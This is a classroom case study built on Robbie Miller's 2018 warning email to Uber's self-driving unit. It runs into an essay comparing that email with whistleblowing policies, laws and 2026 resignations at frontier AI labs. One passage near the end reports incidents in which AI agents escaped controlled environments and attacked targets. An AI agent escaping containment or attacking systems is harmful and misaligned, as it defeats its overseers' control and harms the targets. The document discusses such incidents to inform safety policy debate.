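In this exercise, students read the email without knowing about the crash and decide what one of its recipients should do within 24 hours. It takes about an hour. The teacher should remove the names of Miller and Uber, because some students will recognise them, but keep the date, Tuesday, March 13, 2018.

Each student plays the vice president of software and receives the extracts with a short list of facts:

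- About 40 test cars operate in one city, with one operator in each since last autumn.
- The site has 254 operators in ten teams, and many of them have worked in two-person crews.
- Every car has a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely check the recordings.
- The chief executive is due to take a ride in April, and the company wants to launch a driverless service by the end of the year.
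- The writer works on the company's trucks, not its cars, and leaves for another job on Friday.

Students have 30 minutes to write down what they would order today, what they would find out by tomorrow and how they would reply to the writer.

A good answer might begin by roughly estimating the risk. A damaged car nearly every other day means about three a week. Most of the damage may be scrapes, but the email does not give enough detail to tell. The vice president should ask for February's damage records, sorted by severity and by whether a person or the software was driving. Supervisors could watch a sample of the operator videos by the next day. The vice president should also speak to the writer at once, because by Friday it will be harder to ask which incidents and operators the email refers to.

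The harder decision is whether to change anything before the answers arrive. On these facts, it is sensible to restore two-person crews from the next shift and park the remaining cars, although the writer is criticising another team's work, some of the claims may be second-hand, and a sudden cut could upset the plans for April. Two-person crews were normal until a few months ago, and a team of 25 could staff 12 cars this way. The other 28 could return later. The company would lose test miles in the meantime, but that matters less if the writer is right that the developers already have more data than they need. Houck gives a larger fleet, more than 90 cars in Arizona, but the decision would be the same because the number of operators limits how many cars can run.

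Some students will want to stop all testing. They can defend that by pointing to the car that drove along a sidewalk, since a second person in the car would not fix a software fault. They should say what evidence would let testing restart. A weaker answer would be to forward the email to a safety team for review, with no deadline, no one in charge and no change to testing in the meantime.

The teacher then tells students that the company's list shows only about two crashes and incidents a month in autonomous mode, and that in most of them another vehicle hit the test car. Students decide whether to relax their orders. The list is somewhat reassuring about the software's collision record, but it leaves out near misses and accidents that happened while people were driving. It also doesn't show whether operators are watching the road, which the video sample could.

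The teacher should tell students about Herzberg's death only after they have handed in both answers. With two groups, the teacher can tell one about the crash at the start and compare how strict the two groups' orders are.

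## Applying the case to warnings inside AI companies

Miller's email appears to have played no part in the debate about dissent at frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. None of the employees, researchers and campaigners discussed below is known to have cited it. Comparing Uber in 2018 with OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026 is therefore an analogy, and a loose one in some respects.

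In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted stronger protections so that staff could raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was too narrow because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. Miller was in a similar position, since the published extracts of his email complain of careless practice and do not accuse Uber of a crime.

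A month before the letter, the press reported on agreements that stopped former OpenAI employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI dropped them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, treats the two events as connected. In October 2024 OpenAI became the first major AI company to disclose its whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* AIWI also credits the letter with influencing SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, though it says elsewhere that it is unknown whether there was a direct link.

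### Five questions about a warning channel

Miller's experience suggests five questions to ask about any arrangement for raising safety concerns:

1. Who receives the concern?
2. Must someone answer by a deadline?
3. Can anyone stop the work in the meantime?
4. How is the sender protected?
5. Can the sender tell an outside body?

Uber ATG did badly on most of them before the crash. It had no safety division for Miller to write to, so he had to choose his own recipients. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, so the same person had to keep the cars running and judge whether they should run. A manager promised Miller a review, but no published account mentions a deadline for it. Executives could have halted testing at any time, but Miller asked that everyone on the project have that power, which implies that most people lacked it.

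Uber ATG had one reporting scheme, which, according to the NTSB, encouraged vehicle operators to report their own and their colleagues' breaches of policy. The scheme covered operators' conduct, whereas Miller was complaining about how managers ran the programme. It also relied on colleagues seeing each other at work, which became much harder once each car had only one operator, and nobody ever reported Vasquez.

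The case is weak evidence about whether companies punish employees who send warnings. There is no sign that Uber punished Miller, but he left three days after sending his email, so the company had little opportunity to.

Miller could have gone to a regulator, but regulators had few rules to enforce. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing automated vehicles, and the federal government only invited developers to submit safety assessments. An official who received Miller's email could have questioned Uber but might have struggled to identify a rule the company had broken.

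After the crash, Uber ATG set up a separate safety department under someone with long experience in safety management. It moved the operational safety and training teams from the operations department to the new one, making them independent of the people who developed and tested the cars. It also introduced "concern reporting", which let any employee report a problem and request a halt to testing. Concern reporting was close to what Miller had proposed but weaker, because someone else still decided whether to stop testing.

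The NTSB did not report a deadline for answering these requests or any specific protection for the people who made them. In August 2020, Uber also promised to publish more safety information, according to *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020). But publishing information that the company chooses to release is different from letting an employee take a concern to a regulator.

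It is hard to say how well the new arrangements worked. When the NTSB adopted its report, Uber ATG was still testing only on its short, slow loop in Pittsburgh, where employees had much less to worry about than in Tempe. In December 2020, before the full safety management system was due to be in place, Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another self-driving company.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

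Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). It has since published one for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company commits to as its models become more capable. Employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and the reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. AIWI points out that the policy does not cover other misconduct, which Anthropic handles under policies it had not published.

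This limit would matter to someone in Miller's position. Uber's rules allowed much of the bad practice he described, such as keeping operators with repeated driving infractions. An Anthropic employee with a similar complaint might have no breach to report.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other channels, a forum for suggesting safety improvements and an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services. A proposal like Miller's, to put a second person back in each car, would fit the forum well. But the anonymous channel is specifically for breaches of the scaling policy, so an employee worried about a lawful and permitted practice may have to raise the concern openly.

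OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is broader. It applies equally to workplace conduct, business practices and the safety or societal impact of the company's technology, so a complaint like Miller's would fall within its scope. It offers anonymous reporting, sets out how to take a concern to more senior people, and forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, so an employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected. OpenAI (2026) says the policy protects employees' right to make "protected disclosures", a legal term that includes certain reports to government agencies.

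The policy also promises that only people with a legitimate need to know will be involved in a report. This protects the sender, but it limits who can notice a pattern across reports. Miller wanted more staff to have access to Uber's incident database for that reason. A company can get some of both benefits by keeping the sender's name secret while sharing the technical details widely.

Outsiders have generally preferred OpenAI's whistleblower policy to Anthropic's, as the headline of Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* suggests. Both companies are ahead of some competitors. When AIWI assessed OpenAI's 13-page policy, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs.

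Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have an equivalent of Uber's concern reporting that gives any employee the right to request a halt. Labs do sometimes stop, as OpenAI did in autumn 2026 when it shelved the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after the model failed the company's safety tests. But that was a company decision about a release, and it does not show what would happen if a junior researcher asked for a pause in a training run.

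Executives fear that giving employees this power would make their companies unmanageable, or that staff would release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. Transformer considers both fears justified. The first applies mainly to a right to stop work. Uber's compromise partly addresses it because managers can refuse a request for a halt, though they would find it harder to claim later that nobody had asked. The second fear is a reason to have a trusted regulator to whom employees can safely show confidential material.

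### What the law adds

Drew reported that California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both require protections for whistleblowers. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, forbids frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, or using contracts to prevent such reports. These employees can report to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority.

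SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and give the sender a monthly update on the investigation. The monthly update is the closest any of these arrangements comes to a deadline, and it improves on an open-ended promise like the one Miller received. It would still have been too slow for him, since the crash came five days after his email. The law does not require a company to pause any work while it investigates.

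The law is also narrow. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they must be reporting a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Miller would have met neither requirement even if the law had applied to Uber, because he managed truck operations and was warning about cars that could kill a few people at a time. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they report suspected violations of the law.

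The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would suit a case like Miller's better. It would protect people who report a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It does not have SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties but, like SB 53, it would neither give anyone the power to stop work nor set a deadline for a reply. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

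### Leaving and staying

In autumn 2026, two employees of frontier labs resigned and warned the public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his departure on September 8. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing to build superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also urged other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*).

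Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of the company's technology. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he said he was leaving the industry, so his motives are less suspect than Miller's were after he moved to Pronto. His evidence is more limited than Miller's, however, because Miller described things that had already gone wrong. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but feared it would cut corners in future.

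Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act as people intend, replied publicly that he agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. He was giving a personal view, and he stayed in his job.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October and explained why in The Atlantic. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this approach no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that a single human mistake cannot cause a disaster.

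Robinson's argument is close to the NTSB's analysis of Uber, which treated the second operator and Volvo's emergency braking as layers of protection that Uber ATG had removed. The board also adapted its definition of safety culture from one that a British advisory committee on nuclear installations proposed in 1993.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Like Uber's response in December 2018, this was mostly a list of improvements. It did not settle Robinson's central claim that the company was launching products too fast to take enough care.

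Five days after the news of Robinson's resignation, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who prioritise safety to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio has an interest here too, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and his letter was also a recruitment appeal. Unlike Miller's employer, LawZero has no shareholders who would profit.

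Bengio granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. Miller's case supports this. His email was useful because he knew how often cars were damaged and how Uber ATG handled near misses. Once he left, he could no longer ask what had happened to the promised review, and the public learned of his warning only nine months later.

However, employees who stay may not speak up. Coxon described an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which people accept the race and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Among the signatories of the 2024 letter, Neel Nanda still works at Google DeepMind, while William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler left OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, according to AIWI. They evidently did not think criticising the labs in public ruled out working for one.

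The better choice probably depends on the complaint. An employee who knows of a specific fault that managers could fix has good reason to report it early and stay until someone answers. Miller reported his concerns and left the same week. If an employee has to leave, agreeing on a date for the reply and finding a colleague to follow up would help. Coxon objected to the race itself, and no internal channel could have resolved that.

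Outside evaluators can find safety problems without relying on an employee to speak up. The nonprofit METR has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI's promise to work more with outside testers would extend this scrutiny. An evaluator inside Uber ATG could have asked how often supervisors watched the operator videos and discovered that they rarely did.

Evaluators can miss problems that an insider would know to look for, so they work best alongside a reporting channel for employees. Anthropic's policy may help connect the two, because AIWI reads it as letting evaluation organisations use the company's reporting channel too.

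### How far the analogy holds

Miller had incidents he could count and a remedy Uber could easily adopt. Uber could have checked his figure for damaged cars against its repair records and acted on his main proposals within days. Many warnings about AI concern harms that have never occurred, such as human extinction, and the remedy may be to slow down a whole industry. No company can use its records to confirm a 10 percent chance of extinction. A lab that paused alone would also fall behind its competitors, which might be less careful.

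Secrecy makes some AI warnings look vaguer than they are. Confidentiality agreements limited what the signers of the 2024 letter could reveal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed this problem at the time. Miller could be specific because he was writing to colleagues, and the public saw the details only because The Information obtained his email. Some employees of AI labs may have written equally detailed messages that nobody outside their companies has read.

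The contrast has also weakened. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reported that Robinson pointed to incidents since the start of summer 2026 in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from controlled environments and attacked various targets. A lab can count such events, much as Uber could count near misses. An employee could now write an email much like Miller's, stating how many agents had escaped in the past month and how long each investigation took, and proposing that the lab restrict agents' network access until it finds the cause. But the step from such incidents to human extinction is much longer than the step from a car that hits things to a car that hits a person.

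A more basic problem is that people remember Miller's email because someone died. Suppose a company receives 50 alarming emails in a year and a serious accident follows one of them. Journalists will look for that email, and the other 49 will probably stay private. The public then sees one warning that came true, although only one in 50 did. The case therefore cannot show how often such warnings are right. Knowing about the crash also makes the email look more like a prediction of it than it was.

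Better evidence would have to include warnings that were not followed by a disaster. AIWI has summarised 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026 that involved AI safety risks and the leadership of frontier companies. These cases came to light without a famous accident, but the sample is small, and people known to a whistleblower organisation may not be typical. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised annual summaries of employees' reports, which should eventually provide more evidence.

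A company can have a duty to investigate a warning before it knows whether the warning is right. Investigating often takes little effort. At Uber ATG, a few supervisors could have spent a day watching operator videos. Even if most such checks found nothing, they would be worth doing when the warning is specific, the sender is in a position to know, and someone could die.

A duty to stop work is harder to justify, because it depends on what stopping costs. Parking some test cars for a week is cheap and easy to reverse, so a plausible warning is enough to justify it. Halting a large training run may cost a lot, and a lab that did so after every complaint would invite frivolous ones. A lab could reasonably ask for stronger evidence before a long halt, as long as it looks for that evidence quickly and limits the riskiest activity in the meantime.

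By this standard, whether Uber handled Miller's warning properly depends on what the manager who promised a review did over the next five days, not on the crash. No published account describes what the manager did.
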